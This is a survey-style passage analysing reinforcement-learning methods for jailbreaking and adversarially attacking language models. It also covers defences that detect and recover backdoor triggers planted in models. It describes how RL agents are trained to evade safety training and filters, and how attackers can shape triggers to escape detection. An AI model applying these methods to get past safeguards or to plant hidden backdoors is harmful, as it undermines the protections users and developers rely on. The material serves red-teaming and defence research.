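RLPrompt trains its policy with soft Q-learning, in which the agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices random. Guo, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient (Soft) Q-Learning for Text Generation with Limited Good Data*, adapted this method to text. A language model computes a raw score for every token before the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Guo and colleagues treat those raw scores as the Q-values. The value of a state is then

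V(s) = log of the sum of exp Q(s, a) over all tokens a

If there is no discounting and the only reward R comes at the end, the optimal policy satisfies the following equation from any position t onwards:

V(sₜ) = R − log π(token t) − … − log π(last token)

Training reduces the difference between the two sides. The final reward appears in the equation for every position, so it affects early tokens directly.

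In a small hypothetical example, the vocabulary has four tokens: *lamp*, *soup*, *seven* and *green*. The agent puts two of them in front of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier labels the result. The pair *lamp soup* makes the classifier call every review positive and earns 3, while the other fifteen pairs have no effect and earn 0. The untrained policy gives each token a probability of 1/4, so each −log π is 1.39. V is log 4, also 1.39.

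When the agent tries *lamp soup*, the right side of the equation for the first position is 3 + 1.39 + 1.39 = 5.77. The left side is 1.39, so the difference is 4.39. For a pair that earns no reward, the difference is 1.39. Training makes the sampled tokens more likely in proportion to this difference. The 1.39 that all pairs share cancels out over many samples, because raising all four tokens' scores equally leaves their probabilities unchanged. The remaining 3 makes both *lamp* and *soup* more likely.

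A one-step rule would be slower. It compares the value of each state with the value of the next, and before any training the state after *lamp* has no higher estimated value than the state after *green*. At first the rule reinforces only *soup*. It reinforces *lamp* only once the estimate for the state after *lamp* has risen. In a five-token trigger, the reward signal would have to pass back through four such steps. Guo and colleagues combine both rules in training.

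In the exact solution, the probability of a sequence is proportional to e raised to its reward:

| Choice | Before training | At the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| *lamp* as first token | 25% | 66% |
| *soup* after *lamp* | 25% | 87% |
| The pair *lamp soup* | 6% | 57% |

The agent is now most likely to choose *lamp*, although *lamp* has no effect by itself. Greedy search would have no basis for keeping it unless it kept all four first tokens. After training, RLPrompt takes the most probable token at each step, which here gives *lamp soup*.

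The scale of the reward also matters. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token sequences. If only one worked, its reward would have to exceed 54 for the optimal policy to choose it half the time. In the style task, Deng and colleagues rescaled scores between 0 and 1 to a range from −20 to 80.

But no rule for sharing credit helps until the agent first succeeds. The untrained agent finds *lamp soup* once in sixteen tries, but in a real vocabulary it would probably never find a working pair. Designers therefore need a dense reward, such as the classifier's probability, or a policy that starts near sequences that already work. Guo and colleagues trained an agent to write universal attacks on an entailment classifier, using the classifier's score as the reward. The agent produced stronger and more varied attacks than a policy-gradient method that had first imitated ordinary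 text. They did not compare the agent with the search of Wallace and colleagues, explaining that the older method wasn't designed to write readable sentences.

### Adapting old triggers to a new model

*Can Reinforcement Learning Unlock the Hidden Dangers in Aligned Large Language Models?* (Bahrami Karkevandi, Vishwamitra and Najafirad, 2024) uses the RLPrompt design to attack a chat model. The agent first learns to imitate triggers that GCG found on Vicuna, an open model. It then adapts them to a second model, Mistral, from which it receives only text.

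The reward is BERTScore, which uses a language model's embeddings to measure how similar Mistral's reply is to a reference sentence that agrees to the request. A reply can earn partial credit for moving towards agreement, so the reward is much denser than a yes-or-no verdict.

Bahrami Karkevandi and colleagues trained on 100 harmful requests and tested on 400 others. GCG's single trigger for all requests, copied unchanged from Vicuna, already had an attack success rate of 0.88 on the training requests and 0.87 on the test requests. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 0.93 and 0.91, or about 16 more successes on the test set. If the two test results are treated as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from just below zero to about 8 percentage points. The interval doesn't include variation between training runs, for which the paper gives no figures.

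The experiment covers only one target model, Mistral. The method needs only text access to Mistral, but the starting triggers came from a search with full access to Vicuna. An agent starting from nothing would have had a much harder task. The agent was also the only method that could learn from Mistral's replies. Random edits to the same triggers, scored with the same number of queries, might have produced some or all of the gain.

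An attack counted as successful if the model's reply contained no phrase from a list of refusals. A reply that agrees to the request and then continues with something harmless or incoherent passes this test, and the reward encourages such replies because it measures similarity to a sentence of agreement. Bahrami Karkevandi and colleagues acknowledge that the test is not robust and call their results preliminary.

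### Choosing a position and a substitute

An attacker can shrink the search by changing words already in the input. A twenty-word sentence has twenty positions to choose from, while adding a token means choosing from tens of thousands. The altered text fits only that input, so it isn't a universal trigger, but the policy that produces it can work on any input.

In *Modeling Adversarial Attack on Pre-trained Language Models as Sequential Decision Making*, Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) split each step into choosing a word to replace and choosing a synonym for it. The agent learns only how to choose the word. To choose the synonym, the program tries each one on a list and keeps the one with the highest immediate reward. The edited text becomes the next state, so later choices can take earlier edits into account.

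At each step, the agent's reward is the drop in the classifier's probability for the correct label, minus penalties for lost fluency and changed meaning. At the end, it receives 1 if the attack succeeds and −1 if it fails. The method therefore needs the classifier's probabilities as well as its final label, so a plain-text reply would not be enough.

On six datasets, the attack succeeded against the BERT classifier more often than three established methods, which rank the words by importance once and then replace them in that order. Its lead over the best of the three ranged from 0.6 to 5.3 percentage points. Part of this lead may come from the choice of synonyms. When Fang and colleagues gave their agent the same substitution method as BERT-Attack, one of the three, the agent succeeded on 76.2% of news articles, compared with 74.6% for BERT-Attack, and on 84.3% of short film reviews, compared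 with 83.2%. With about a thousand texts per dataset, differences this small could be due to chance.

The learned policy had a clearer advantage in speed. BERT-Attack runs the classifier once for every word to rank them, so its time grows steeply with the length of the text, while the agent's time stayed nearly constant. The policy also transferred to longer texts. After training on short film reviews, it succeeded on 88.2% of long ones, almost as many as a policy trained on long reviews, while an untrained policy succeeded on 56.1%. Little of what the policy learned carried over between news and film reviews.

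People agreed with the original label somewhat less often when they read the altered texts (79% instead of 88% on one entailment dataset), so some of the successful attacks had probably changed the right answer.

### What training adds to a greedy search

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do the reverse in *RL-ATTACK* and train a model to choose the substitute words. To find the positions, their program removes each word in turn and measures how much the target model's confidence in the correct answer falls. A BERT network then proposes replacements for the most influential words, and a greedy search tries them. Reinforcement learning changes only a small part of that network, so the network before this training makes a good control, since the search is the same and only the quality of the proposals differs.

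They tested three rewards, all based on the target's confidence in the correct label before and after the edit:

| Reward | Confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.5 | Falls from 0.5 to 0.1 | Stays at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain drop | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Drop passed through a sigmoid, which squeezes it between 0 and 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Drop times the original confidence | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0 |

The second version limits the influence of extreme cases. But because the update has no baseline, it also makes useless edits more likely whenever the agent samples them, and only averaging corrects this. The third version favours success on inputs where the target was confident. None of the three versions was consistently best across 99 configurations. Validation results also did not predict later success well. Four trained versions with the same validation score left between 2% and 22% of the evaluation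 cases unbroken.

The trained attacker reduced the accuracy of BERT classifiers to 2.0% on SNLI and to 0.9% and 0.8% on two versions of MNLI, all entailment datasets. The untrained attacker reduced it to 5.7%, 3.0% and 2.1%. The trained attacker needed 13 to 16 queries per text, and the untrained one needed 14 to 32. Attacks that see only the classifier's final label used 1,000 queries per text, which suggests that seeing its probabilities greatly reduces the number of queries needed.

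For chat models, Chen and colleagues trained on 16,776 prompts from a collection of real jailbreak attempts and tested on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. The percentages below are the share of replies that a judge still rated safe after the attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack. PAIR, the comparison method from outside the paper, uses a language model to rewrite the whole prompt.

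| Judge | Target model | Trained | Untrained | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Llama 2 7B | 82.0% | 87.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 11.5% | 15.5% | 28.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 92.6% | 97.7% | 77.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | Llama 2 7B | 81.0% | 85.3% | 88.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 42.0% | 61.5% | 40.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | GPT-5.4-mini | 84.0% | 84.4% | 97.0% |

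Training helped in all six rows, but only the 19.5-point gain on GPT-3.5-Turbo is clearly larger than the noise, given standard errors of 3 to 5 points for the trained attacker. Greedy search with an untrained network already achieves most of the effect.

To save money, Chen and colleagues trained the agent against Llama Guard, a classifier that labels prompts as safe or unsafe, without querying the target chat models. They rewarded the agent for lowering the classifier's confidence in the correct label and hypothesized that the same edits would work on chat models. The gains suggest that this was partly true. The paper describes its method in general as tailored to each target, but the attack on chat models was not.

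The attacker used 17 to 34 queries per prompt, not counting training queries. Training saved about 13 queries per prompt in the best case and almost none in most others. Even in the best case, the attacker would need about 1,300 attacks to make up for one training query per prompt, if queries to the classifier and the target cost the same. Some attackers can't get more queries even if they pay. Chen and colleagues left out the most advanced commercial models because their providers ban accounts that send harmful prompts.

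### One opening phrase or many responses

Both GCG and the agent of Bahrami Karkevandi and colleagues try to make the model open its reply with an agreeing phrase. Geisler and colleagues argue that this is the wrong objective. In one of their examples, the search raised the probability of the phrase above 60%, but the model then completed its answer harmlessly. The phrase is also the same for every target model, though models differ in how they would begin a harmful reply.

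One proposed objective is to maximize the expected reward over all the responses the model might give. If the reward is a judge's well-calibrated probability of harm, this equals the probability of a harmful response. Suppose one trigger produces an agreeing phrase 60% of the time but a harmful answer only 3% of the time, while another produces the phrase 10% of the time and a harmful answer 30% of the time. Maximizing the expected reward would select the second trigger, whereas maximizing the probability of the phrase would select the first.

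To estimate this expectation, the program samples several responses and has a judge score them. The REINFORCE formula then uses the scores to guide the search, and each response's baseline is the average score of the others. The policy is the target model itself, but its parameters stay fixed and only the added tokens change. The method still needs the target's gradients, so it improves gradient-guided search rather than replacing it.

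The new objective roughly doubled the attack success rate on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, with everything else in GCG unchanged. Against a version of Llama 3 with a defence called circuit breakers, the rate rose from 2% to 50%. A developer who had tested that defence only with the fixed phrase would have thought it nearly unbreakable. An agent with text-only access could use the same kind of reward, but it would need several samples per trigger and a judge it can't easily fool.

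### When the training is worth it

If the tester has the target's gradients and needs one trigger, gradient-guided search is the natural first choice, and Geisler and colleagues' result suggests that a better objective can improve it a great deal. *AutoPrompt* performed poorly compared with RLPrompt, which is a reason to check this choice when only a few examples are available.

When an attacker can see scores but not gradients, a greedy search that takes its proposals from an ordinary language model is a strong starting point. None of the experiments with learned attackers gave random or greedy search as many queries as the learned attacker used in total, including training, so nobody has shown that reinforcement learning finds a single trigger with fewer queries. The usual argument for a reusable policy doesn't apply to RLPrompt's classification prompts, because Deng and colleagues discard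 the network after training and keep only the tokens.

Training a policy makes more sense when it reads each new input and a tester has thousands of inputs to attack, as in the work of Fang and colleagues. It also makes more sense when an easily queried stand-in for the target model can answer most of the training queries. Training also suits triggers whose tokens work only in combination, if the reward reflects partial progress. Defenders trying to recover a planted trigger often lack such a reward because most wrong guesses leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

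## Can the same search recover a trigger hidden in a model?

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker trains into a model. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a rare word or short phrase, to some of the training examples and gives them all the same label, called the target label. The trained model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger, but gives the target label when the trigger appears, regardless of the rest of the input. In trigger inversion, a defender tries to recover the particular trigger that the attacker planted, often without knowing whether there is one. This differs from the search in the previous section, where nobody had tampered with the model and any sequence that fooled it counted as a success.

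The objective is almost the same all the same. If G inserts a candidate trigger into a clean input x, the defender looks for the G that minimizes

average over x of loss(t, f(G(x)))

where f is the suspect model and t is the target label. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to t, so it is 4.6 when that probability is 1% and 0.01 when it is 99%. A defender who doesn't know the target label can repeat the search for every label.

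Once the defender has a trigger, the repair step retrains the model to minimize

average over x of [ loss(y, f(x)) + loss(y, f(G(x))) ]

where y is the correct label. The first term preserves accuracy on normal inputs, and the second teaches the model to ignore the trigger.

Most wrong guesses have no effect, so the defender needs a hint about where to look. The published methods differ mainly in where they get that hint.

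### A language model that guesses the trigger

*BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the poisoned training data, which it assumes the defender still has, to guess the trigger's target label. It first trains a classifier on the data and records how the classifier's confidence in each example changes early in training. The classifier learns the shortcut from trigger to label quickly, so its confidence varies most on poisoned examples. The most common label among the 5% of examples with the largest variation becomes the suspected target label.

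For the warm start, a large language model, Llama 3.3 70B, then reads examples with that label and describes any odd pattern they share. It uses this description to insert the suspected trigger into examples with other labels, and the backdoored classifier scores the altered texts. The language model receives the classifier's loss on the target label as feedback, revises its prompt and tries again. In one worked example, it identified a strange abbreviation on the first reading. Inserting the abbreviation into a sentence about a film raised the classifier's probability for the target label from about 0.5% to 99.7%, if the printed numbers are the usual raw scores. The last step is the retraining described above.

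Zhang and colleagues call this prompt-driven reinforcement learning, but it changes only the text of the language model's prompt and trains no policy weights. The method is closer to tuning hyperparameters with a language model than to REINFORCE or PPO. The equations define the reward as the loss and maximize it, which would push the search away from the target label, so the reward is presumably the negative of the loss.

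The tests covered three text classification datasets and four kinds of trigger: a rare word, a whole sentence, a biblical writing style and a fixed sentence structure. Averaged over these twelve cases, the attack success rate fell from 93.29% to 14.29%, compared with 27.98% for the next best defence, MuScleLoRA. Clean accuracy fell from 91.86% to 88.62%. The abstract gives the reduction in attack success as 76.2%, but the two averages differ by 79.0 percentage points, a relative reduction of 84.7%. MuScleLoRA's twelve results average 29.55%, not the reported 27.98%.

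MuScleLoRA failed almost completely in two cases, both on news articles, and these account for most of the difference between the two defences' overall averages. In the other ten cases, the average attack success rate was 15.7% for MuScleLoRA and 15.2% for BadLLM-TG. BadLLM-TG's advantage is that it had no such failures, although in one case it lowered clean accuracy from 90.55% to 70.26%.

An ablation, in which Zhang and colleagues removed one component at a time, tests whether the victim's feedback matters. The figures are attack success rates on a dataset of hate speech:

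| Trigger | No defence | BadLLM-TG without reward feedback | Full BadLLM-TG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 99.0% | 26.3% | 18.5% |
| Sentence | 100.0% | 66.1% | 7.8% |
| Sentence structure | 98.3% | 99.7% | 29.1% |
| Writing style | 85.5% | 55.6% | 11.3% |

Feedback adds little when the trigger is a rare word, because a rare word is easy to spot by reading. Without feedback, the method gave no protection against the structural trigger, and clean accuracy fell by 37 points. The victim's scores are clearly useful, but the ablation doesn't test them with a simpler search, such as collecting many independent guesses and choosing the best.

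The conditions also favoured the defender. The victim was BERT-base, a small classifier by current standards, and the attacker had poisoned 20% of the training data (10% to 40% in a further test). If the attacker relabels 20 of every 100 examples in a balanced two-class dataset, 29% of the examples with the target label contain the trigger, so someone reading those examples would soon see it several times. The retraining data also include the poisoned examples with their false labels. For every 100 original examples, the model is retrained on 120 that contain a trigger, and up to 40 of those have the wrong label.

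### Words that only look like triggers

Someone who downloads a finished model usually doesn't have its training data. The greedy search that Li and colleagues published in 2025 needs only the model and 50 clean examples per class. It scores each candidate trigger by a margin, which is low for a strong trigger. The margin is the probability of an example's correct label minus the probability of the target label, averaged over clean examples from the other classes.

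Used alone, the margin favours false triggers, which are ordinary words with a strong natural link to the target label. Adding "magnificent" to a bad film review makes a sentiment classifier more positive, but no attacker planted that effect. A follow-up paper, *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), ranked about 30,000 tokens by margin on a classifier with a planted three-word phrase. The top ten for the positive label included "Effective" and "proficient", while a word from the planted phrase ranked 830th. A search that keeps twenty candidates would discard it in the first round. The best margins also pointed to the wrong target label, and a clean model showed a larger gap between the two labels than the poisoned one.

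The 2025 method has two ways of screening out false triggers. One is an explicit blacklist. Before the search, the original model, from before fine-tuning, estimates how strongly each token suggests each label by itself. At the thresholds that Li and colleagues chose, this removes 3,088 positive and 3,028 negative tokens. A stricter list would catch more false triggers but might also remove the planted words. The method therefore adds a penalty to the score:

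score(z) = margin(z) + λ × similarity(z)

z is the candidate, and λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. The similarity is the average cosine similarity between the model's internal activations for the candidate and for clean examples of the target class. "Magnificent" produces activations much like those of a positive review, so it gets a large penalty. A neutral planted phrase leads to the same label without producing similar activations, so it keeps a good score.

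Li and colleagues tested this on five poisoned and five clean versions of FLAN-T5-small, a small language model used as a classifier. A planted word was among the top five single tokens in all five poisoned models. They list three-token results for two of the models, where the complete phrase ranked first and second. The detection scores separated the poisoned models from the clean ones, but the paper gives no threshold fixed in advance.

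The 2026 version instead compares the direction in which a candidate shifts an example's activations with the direction from that example to real examples of the target class. Lower scores are better. With λ = 50, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 ≈ 16.6 and the planted word scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 ≈ 5.8. The planted word rises from 830th place to second, and the former top ten all fall to 554th or below.

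The improvement also held on a model with 4 billion parameters that sorted questions into seven topics. Li and colleagues poisoned the data in two ways and trained ten models for each, using the three-word trigger, so each set of models had 30 planted tokens to find. The new method recovered 25 tokens in the first set and all 30 in the second. Without the penalty, the same search found 5 and 8, and the gradient-guided search of Wallace and colleagues found 8 and none. The search without the penalty also flagged all ten clean models as poisoned, while the new method flagged one.

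The search needed 1,400 minutes on one GPU to reach this accuracy for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, while the method of Wallace and colleagues took 75 minutes. A variant that searches embedding vectors took 20 minutes, though it can detect a backdoor but not recover the trigger. Both searches also assume that the model chooses from a fixed set of one-token answers.

An attacker who knows about the penalty can evade detection by choosing a trigger that resembles the false ones. When Li and colleagues planted a trigger made of two strongly positive words, neither variant detected any of the ten poisoned models. The backdoor also spread to other positive words, which had a median attack success rate of 42%, compared with 13% in models with the neutral trigger. The planted trigger was also easier to catch in use, because an existing filter for improbable words removed both words.

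### Extracting the trigger from memorized text

A chat model has no short list of labels to test, and trying its whole vocabulary takes too long. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft, describes a scanner that draws candidate triggers from the training data the model has memorized. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. Models with backdoors often respond with poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects outputs under 510 different sampling settings and picks out the strings that recur.

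The scanner then scores pieces of these strings as candidate triggers, using three signs of an active backdoor: the other prompt tokens attend little to the trigger tokens, the model's output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from what the model would write without the candidate. It keeps the ten best candidates and flags the model if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

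The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat one hostile sentence and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models trained to write insecure code. When it missed a model, either the trigger was not among the recurring strings or the scoring ranked it too low.

These figures cover less variety than they seem to, because all 41 models had the same trigger and the same target sentence. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 39 of them on data in which half the examples were poisoned, which makes memorization more likely. The 13 clean models produced no false alarms, but with so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. At that rate, scanning thousands of public models could produce hundreds of false alarms.

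Microsoft's announcement of the scanner, *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), states the aim of finding backdoors without assuming anything about the trigger or the behaviour. The search for candidate triggers comes close to this, but the final decision doesn't, because it uses one measure for repeated output and another for insecure code. A different kind of backdoor might need a third measure.

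*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a harder case, a backdoor that responds to prompts expressing obsession with a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 freely sampled texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test used one sampling setting instead of 510, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say their scanner focuses on fixed triggers. Even so, the result shows that memorized text may be of little help when the trigger is a topic or attitude.

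### Jailbreaks and natural trojans

False triggers are also a problem in chat models, where they are jailbreaks. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assume the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. GCG and two other gradient-guided searches never recovered a planted trigger, and instead converged on strings that jailbreak the model.

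Hughes and colleagues did better with a much simpler method. They tested about 24,000 random tokens and the planted trigger one at a time, then ranked them by attack success rate. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. But the researchers put the trigger on the list themselves and inserted every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training, so the result shows that a defender can often recognize a trigger, not that she can find one. Such a list would not include an unknown phrase of several tokens.

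A candidate can rank first without being the planted trigger. In one safety classifier, 97% of random tokens changed the label from unsafe to safe, and in one chat model the planted trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues therefore add a measure of how much a candidate weakens the link between the input and the parameters that control the behaviour, such as refusal. Planted triggers weakened this link more than most jailbreak strings did, so the measure removed most false candidates. The researchers give a cutoff of 0.70 in their method but use 0.80 in their results, so the filter still needs testing on new models. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* also reports that some techniques flag poisoned models, but none reliably finds the backdoor, and the search is likely to turn up jailbreaks.

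*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the final report of TrojAI, a research programme on backdoors, or "trojans", run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. It describes "natural trojans", which are weaknesses that models develop from shortcuts in ordinary training data, such as always associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these much like planted triggers. A successful inversion therefore doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model, although the weakness may need fixing either way.

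Reese and colleagues call inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew. The main alternative is to look for statistical anomalies in a model's weights, which is faster but works less well on large models and provides no trigger as evidence.

Reese and colleagues are much more pessimistic about large language models. They consider traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for these models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. Yet one TrojAI team separated poisoned from clean language models perfectly in one round by looking for unusually well memorized text, much as Microsoft's scanner does. Their pessimism therefore applies most clearly to searches through the vocabulary. Reese and colleagues also regard complete removal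 as unsolved. After BadLLM-TG's repair, about one in seven triggered attacks still succeeded.

### When part of a trigger is enough

Greedy search relies on partial triggers having some effect, and they often do. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of a planted trigger's tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. A larger Llama model often responded to three of the five tokens, while the Phi-4-mini models were less sensitive to incomplete triggers. The scanner also recovered two strings that worked every time, though they shared little more than a punctuation mark with the planted trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger can activate a backdoor.

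A substitute trigger is enough to show that a model is compromised. It may be less useful for repair, since a model that learns to ignore the substitute might still respond to the original trigger.

Partial effects would also give a reinforcement learning agent a dense reward. None of these inversion methods trains a policy on that reward, so nobody has shown whether an agent would need fewer trials than greedy search. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train the model further so that only the exact trigger works. That would defeat greedy search and leave the agent with a sparse reward.

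## Which rewards, actions and episode lengths make attack search work?

Attacks on chat models are usually whole prompts, such as a jailbreak that wraps a harmful request in several sentences of fiction or role play. An agent that built such a prompt token by token, without knowing which texts make sense, would almost never succeed. Some designers therefore have the agent choose from a short list of rewriting operations, which a separate language model carries out. Others use a language model as the agent and train it to write the complete prompt.

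### Picking from a menu of edits

*When LLM Meets DRL* (Chen, Nie and colleagues, 2024) describes RLbreaker, a system whose agent chooses among five operations: rephrase the prompt, shorten it, expand it, write a similar one, or cross it with another. The agent is a small network that takes an embedding of the current prompt and outputs a probability for each operation. A helper model applies the chosen edit to a template, a text with a slot for the harmful request. The program then fills the slot, sends the prompt to the target model and scores the reply. An episode ends after five edits, or earlier if the score passes a threshold.

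The reward is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the reply and a reference answer, which a model without safety training wrote for the same request. Chen and colleagues chose this measure because target models sometimes produced harmful text unrelated to the request, which a harm detector would have counted as a success. The reward is also dense, since every edit gets a graded score.

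With GPT-4 as the judge, RLbreaker succeeded on 52.5% of test requests against Llama 2 70B, 100% against Mixtral 8x7B and 36.9% against GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPTFUZZER, an evolutionary attack that chooses its edits at random, reached 15.0%, 56.9% and 10.3%. RLbreaker tried several templates per request, and GPT-4's verdicts also determined when it could stop. Each extra try gives a judge another chance to accept a failed reply by mistake. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed replies, about 40% of requests will have at least one false success within fifty tries.

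Chen and colleagues also replaced the trained agent with one that picked operations at random, and with a language model that picked them. Both did notably worse. *RL-JACK* (2024), which describes a closely related system, reports the same result for a random agent. These comparisons are the best evidence that learning to choose edits helps, but they may overstate the benefit because the trained agent starts each test from a template that its training produced. The comparison is fair only if the untrained agents start from the same templates.

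In another variant, the agent appended single tokens to the request, with the same similarity reward, and never succeeded. A dense reward therefore isn't enough if the agent has tens of thousands of actions and no good starting policy.

RLbreaker's return adds up the rewards from all the edits, but a success ends the episode. With a success threshold of 0.7 and no discounting, a reply that scores 0.75 after the first edit gives a return of 0.75, while five near misses at 0.65 give 3.25. Taken literally, the objective favours repeated near misses over a quick success. The agent learned useful choices anyway, but a penalty for each step or a large bonus for success would match the attacker's goal better.

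A trained policy can also work on other target models, but how well depends on which model it was trained against. The agent trained against Llama 2 7B succeeded on 75% of requests to Vicuna 7B, while the agent trained against Vicuna 7B succeeded on 20% of requests to Llama 2 7B. Chen and colleagues suggest that a target with stronger safety training forces the agent to learn better strategies.

### Training a model to write the prompt

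The other, older design appears in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), which trained a language model to write questions that make a chatbot reply offensively. Reinforcement learning raised the share of questions that drew offensive replies from 3.7%, measured on half a million questions, to over 40%. The reward was a classifier's score for the reply, minus a penalty for drifting from the original language model. The penalty kept the questions close to natural language. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) extended this objective with novelty rewards for prompts unlike the agent's earlier ones. According to *DiveR-CT* (2024), it also added a bonus for random choices and a penalty for gibberish.

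A prompt-writing model chooses one token at a time from a large vocabulary, as did the token-level version of RLbreaker, which failed to learn. The prompt-writing model can learn because pretraining has already made nearly all of its samples readable text. It can also produce approaches that aren't on any menu. The menu-based agent is much smaller and easier to train, but it depends on the starting templates and the helper model's capability.

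### Changing one part at a time

Most papers on attack agents present a complete system, so it is hard to tell which part made it work. In *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*, Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the RLbreaker design and varied its parts separately. They attacked four open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, usually trained the agent on 20 harmful requests, and ran each experiment with five random seeds. They counted a reply as a success if its similarity to the reference answer was at least 0.7 and it contained no refusal phrase.

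The main comparison was between a dense reward, based on the similarity, and a sparse reward, based on whether the similarity passed 0.7. The last column of the table combines the published confidence intervals, treating the runs as independent.

| Target model | Unmodified requests | Sparse reward | Dense reward | Dense minus sparse, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.8% | 32.4% | 36.8% | +4.4 (−1.7 to 10.5) |
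| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.0% | 31.4% | 35.2% | +3.8 (0.8 to 6.8) |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.3% | 63.1% | 46.4% | −16.7 (−22.9 to −10.5) |
| Tiny-aya | 38.8% | 59.2% | 49.4% | −9.8 (−14.9 to −4.7) |

In the abstract, Mohammedalamen and colleagues name dense rewards and long episodes as the main drivers of success. The table doesn't support this for dense rewards, because the two largest and clearest differences favour the sparse reward.

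They suggest that sparse rewards do badly against models that refuse more often, because the agent then rarely gets any signal. This is plausible, but the baselines don't fit it well. Qwen3-4B answered fewer unmodified requests than Llama 3.2 3B, yet the sparse reward worked far better on Qwen. The baseline intervals are wide, so it is uncertain which model actually refuses more often.

Another possible explanation lies in the formulas. The main text defines the dense reward as the average similarity over the requests, but the appendix defines the two rewards as

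dense = highest similarity among the requests / T

sparse = share of requests with similarity above 0.7 and no refusal phrase

where T is the maximum episode length. A printed example fits the appendix version. It gives a total reward of 0.47 after 18 steps, which is what an average highest similarity of 0.65 would produce with T = 25. Adding up undivided similarities would have given about 12.

Suppose the program attacks twenty requests together. One prompt template gets a similarity of 0.9 on a single request and fails on the rest, while another gets 0.9 on all twenty. Under the appendix formula, both earn the same dense reward, but the sparse reward is 0.05 for the first template and 1 for the second. The sparse reward therefore gives more useful feedback than the dense one on a target that many attacks can break. It also has the advantage of being almost identical to the measure of success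 used in the evaluation.

The evidence for dense rewards is stronger when filters protect the target. Mohammedalamen and colleagues placed a safety classifier from the Llama Guard or ShieldGemma family before and after each model, and replaced anything it flagged with a fixed refusal. The dense reward beat the sparse reward in every combination, as one would expect if the filters made successes rarer. These runs were limited to 10,000 steps, so the sparse reward might have caught up in longer runs.

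### Longer episodes and larger menus

The effect of episode length also depended on the target model. Mohammedalamen and colleagues tried episodes of 5, 10, 25 and 50 steps. Longer episodes helped on both Llama models, five steps worked best on Qwen, and length made almost no difference on Tiny-aya. Long episodes allow a series of edits that only works as a whole, but they make it harder to tell which edit mattered.

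More steps can raise a success rate even without planning. If each try independently succeeds 10% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 41% in five tries and 99.5% in fifty. If a study counts a request as broken after any success, a longer episode has to beat a series of shorter ones with the same total number of queries to show that planning helps.

A menu of ten operations did worse than the original five. Five operations allow 3,125 possible sequences of five edits, while ten allow 100,000, so the agent has much more to explore. But an untrained agent also spends about half its tries on the added operations, and if these are weaker edits, that alone will worsen its results. Testing several menus of equal size would separate the two effects.

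The other changes made less difference. A bonus of 10 or 20 for passing a similarity threshold didn't help, even though it was much larger than the ordinary rewards in an episode, which add up to at most 1 under the appendix formula. Subtracting 1 from each similarity, so that every reward was zero or negative, made the agent worse, especially on Qwen. In theory, this shouldn't change which policy is best if every episode has the same length, so the harm probably came from how the agent learned. PPO performed about as well as double Q-learning, a variant that reduces Q-learning's tendency to overestimate values. Q-learning has difficulty choosing from a whole vocabulary of tokens, but here it had only five actions.

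The agent did best with 20 training requests. Five were too few, and the full set of 520 gave lower scores than 20. Mohammedalamen and colleagues describe no separate test requests, so these results are better evidence of how well the agent learned its training task than of how it would handle new requests. They tuned the learning algorithms only on Llama 3.2 3B, so the settings they chose may suit the other target models less well.

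### What the controls leave open

Mohammedalamen and colleagues write that earlier work on this design lacked a control group, and they add one by sending the harmful requests unmodified. But Chen and colleagues had already tested a random agent, which is a more useful control. The trained agent starts from handwritten jailbreak templates and the unmodified requests have no template, so some of the improvement in the table must come from the templates rather than from training.

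The program also picks its starting template with a bandit rule that favours templates with high past rewards, and it adds successful rewrites to the template collection. An agent that chose its edits at random would benefit from both features. Mohammedalamen and colleagues report no results for such an agent, so their results can't show how much the learned choice of edits contributed.

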